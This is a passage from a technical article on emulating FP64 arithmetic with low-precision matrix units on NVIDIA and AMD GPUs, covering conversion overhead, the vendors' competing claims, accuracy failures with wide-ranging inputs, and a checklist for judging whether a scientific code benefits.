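The measured gains all come from large matrix products, in which the chip converts each number once and uses it thousands of times, whereas the grid update uses each number only a few times. Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's Center for Computational Science, argues that emulation could still help such codes on the B300. A program can write the update as a product of a small matrix of coefficients and blocks of the grid. If the remainders never leave the chip, memory traffic does not grow, and the matrix units could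 do the FP64 work fast enough to use all the bandwidth. In a performance model, this would raise the grid update from 1.3 to 4 teraFLOP/s, but nobody has yet measured the speedup.

Bayraktar, Gunnels and Caday (2026), in *The Missing Fourth Term for the Emulation Tensor Memory Equilibrium (TME) Model*, found that the model had left out the cost of converting the inputs. The matrix units cannot compute remainders, so the chip's ordinary integer units have to do it. This takes about 16 instructions per modulus, or 240 per number with 15 moduli. A B300 executes 75 trillion such instructions per second, which means it can convert data at

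(75 × 10¹² / 240) × 8 bytes = 2.5 TB/s

less than a third of its memory bandwidth. In the grid update, only about half the traffic needs converting, because the other half is output. The limit is therefore about 5 TB/s, or 2.5 teraFLOP/s. The table shows speedups over the B300's native FP64:

| Computation | Matsuoka's earlier projection | Upper limit with conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse matrix times vector | 1.2 | 0.30 |
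| Dense matrix times one vector | – | 0.45 |
| Grid update | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Dense matrix times eight vectors | 24 | 3.6 |
| Large dense matrix product | 104 | not affected |

Values below 1 mean emulation is slower than even the B300's native FP64. The correction is especially credible because two of its authors helped develop NVIDIA's emulation software and had little reason to understate what emulation can do. The upper limits are also generous, since they assume conversion overlaps perfectly with everything else.

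Matsuoka added the missing conversion overhead to the model and now concedes several exceptions. At the current overhead, matrix-vector products should use native FP64, whether the matrix is sparse or dense. Products of large dense matrices would reach only 235 teraFLOP/s on Rubin, about half the theoretical FP8 ceiling.

The three-dimensional Fourier transform, which many simulations use to break a field down into waves, is harder to speed up with emulation. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (Matsuoka, 2026) estimates that a transform on a 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 grid would take 63 to 87 milliseconds with emulated FP64 on a B300, although reading and writing the data takes only 12.9 milliseconds. That would be at most 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as native FP64, and possibly no faster. On Rubin, emulation would be 8 to 11 times slower than native FP64.

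Matsuoka proposes adding a circuit that converts numbers as they arrive from memory, but no existing chip has one. On GPUs with fast FP64 arithmetic, even instant conversion would not speed up the grid update, because memory already limits how fast it runs.

### AMD's objections and NVIDIA's replies

AMD and NVIDIA disagree about how much native FP64 a scientific GPU needs, and both have a commercial interest in the answer. *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (Kampman, 2026) reports that AMD criticized FP64 emulation at the November 2026 supercomputing conference while promoting its MI430X.

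AMD's main objection to emulation is that most simulations don't spend their time on large matrix products. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing, and 10 of the 11 programs they examined had no dominant matrix product. In January 2026, AMD's Nicholas Malaya gave a less extreme estimate, that 60% to 70% of workloads would gain little (TechBriefly, 2026).

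The 10% figure is weak evidence about how researchers use their machines. It counts programs, not hours of computing time, and three of the 11 programs are hardware benchmarks. The selection also contains no quantum chemistry or electronic-structure codes, which gained the most in NVIDIA's tests and take up a lot of computing time at many centres.

NVIDIA replies that the other programs mostly wait for memory. The two companies disagree most about programs that do between about 2 and 10 operations per byte without large matrix products. At 5 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits a program to 17 teraFLOP/s on an H100, while the FP64 units limit it to 33 teraFLOP/s on Rubin. Rubin has nearly six times the bandwidth but would run the program only twice as fast.

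**Extra memory.** Emulation stores a remainder of every number for each modulus. In AMD's largest test, the three matrices took up about 40 GB, and the 16-modulus version needed about twice that for its workspace, tripling the total. FP8 needs even more. Daniel Ernst of NVIDIA replied that this overhead applies to a single operation, not the whole application, and that typical matrices take up a few gigabytes. A program can also reuse the workspace for the next matrix product. The extra memory is therefore a serious problem mainly for programs whose matrices nearly fill the GPU's memory.

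FP64 has codes for infinity and "not a number", which mark overflows and invalid results, and it distinguishes +0 from −0. Integers have none of these, so a simple integer-based emulator could turn an error into an ordinary-looking number. According to Dataconomy, NVIDIA has developed additional algorithms that detect infinities and invalid numbers. Ernst says signed zeros don't matter to most users, and that native matrix products tend not to follow all the rules of the FP64 standard either.

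In AMD's tests, emulated and native matrix products agreed equally well for condition numbers from 1 to 10¹⁷, as long as emulation used enough moduli. These results do not support critics' worry that emulation will fail on ill-conditioned matrices, though both the emulated and native products may still be far from the exact answer to an ill-conditioned problem.

Emulation did fail when the numbers within a row or column varied widely in size. For example, multiplying the row (1, 2⁻⁶⁰) by the column (1, 2⁶⁰) should give 1 + 1 = 2, as native FP64 does. An emulator that keeps 53 bits below the largest number in each row and column rounds 2⁻⁶⁰ to zero in the row and 1 to zero in the column. Both products are then zero, so the emulator returns 0. The AMD team created the same problem by multiplying the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and dividing the matching rows of the other by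 the same powers, which leaves the exact product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same result as before, while the emulated results lost accuracy even for modest powers and became badly wrong when the powers reached about 2³⁴.

Before each matrix product, NVIDIA's library checks the range of the numbers, chooses enough bits to match FP64, and switches to native FP64 if emulation would not be worthwhile. AMD tested GEMMul8 with a fixed number of moduli, so the failure does not show that NVIDIA's library would return wrong answers with its default settings. However, the library's speed depends on the data. On a B300, a program that often falls back to native FP64 would run those products at about 1 teraFLOP/s.

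Emulation also has the advantage that it can give identical results on different chips, because integer sums do not depend on the order of addition. When the AMD team multiplied the same matrices on the MI355X, B200 and GB300, the emulated results matched to the last bit, while the native FP64 results differed.

### MI430X and Rubin HPC

AMD's MI430X, due in 2027, is meant to address the shortage of FP64 by combining substantial native FP64 with the low-precision formats that AI needs. The AMD team plans to use it to compare native FP64 with emulation on the same chip. NVIDIA has announced the Rubin HPC GPU for 2028 but has not disclosed its FP64 performance, so buyers cannot yet compare the two chips.

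When the specifications are available, the ratio of the FP64 vector rate to memory bandwidth will be more informative than the FP64 rate alone. A chip with Rubin's memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s would need about 190 teraFLOP/s of native FP64 to match the H100's ratio of 10 operations per byte. Buyers also need to know whether the FP64 figure is native. NVIDIA has advertised Rubin at 200 teraFLOP/s for FP64 matrix products, but that rate comes from emulation and is six times what other FP64 code can reach.

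### Deciding whether a code can use emulation

1. **Measure the share of time spent on FP64 matrix products.** If they take up a fraction f of the running time and emulation makes them s times as fast, the whole program speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − f + f/s). With s = 3.9, a program that spends 80% of its time on them runs 2.5 times as fast, and one that spends 10% gains only 8%.

2. **Check the size of the matrices.** On a B200 or MI355X, emulation starts to pay at roughly 2,000 to 4,000 rows and columns. For matrices that are not square, the dimension that the two matrices share has to be large. On a B300, matrices of about 1,000 already gain, because native FP64 is so slow.

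3. **Check the memory.** The GPU needs free space of about twice the size of the three matrices for INT8 emulation, and more for FP8. If there is too little, the program can sometimes multiply the matrices in blocks.

4. **Look at the range of the numbers.** If single rows or columns mix very large and very small values, rescaling the problem may help. Otherwise the program should use a library that checks the inputs, and the programmer should find out how often it falls back to native FP64.

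5. **Compare the results with native FP64.** The test should use difficult inputs as well as typical ones, and should cover the number of iterations and intermediate quantities in addition to the final answer. MuST's 31-bit run would have passed a check of the energy alone.

6. **Time the whole program on the GPUs under consideration.** Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on a B200 with native FP64, 80 of them for large matrix products. At the rates AMD measured, emulation cuts the total to about 43 minutes. On a B300, the emulated products would take about 39 minutes. If the other 20 minutes consist of work like the grid update, they would grow to about 70, for a total of 109. If they are limited by FP64 arithmetic, they would grow to about ten hours.
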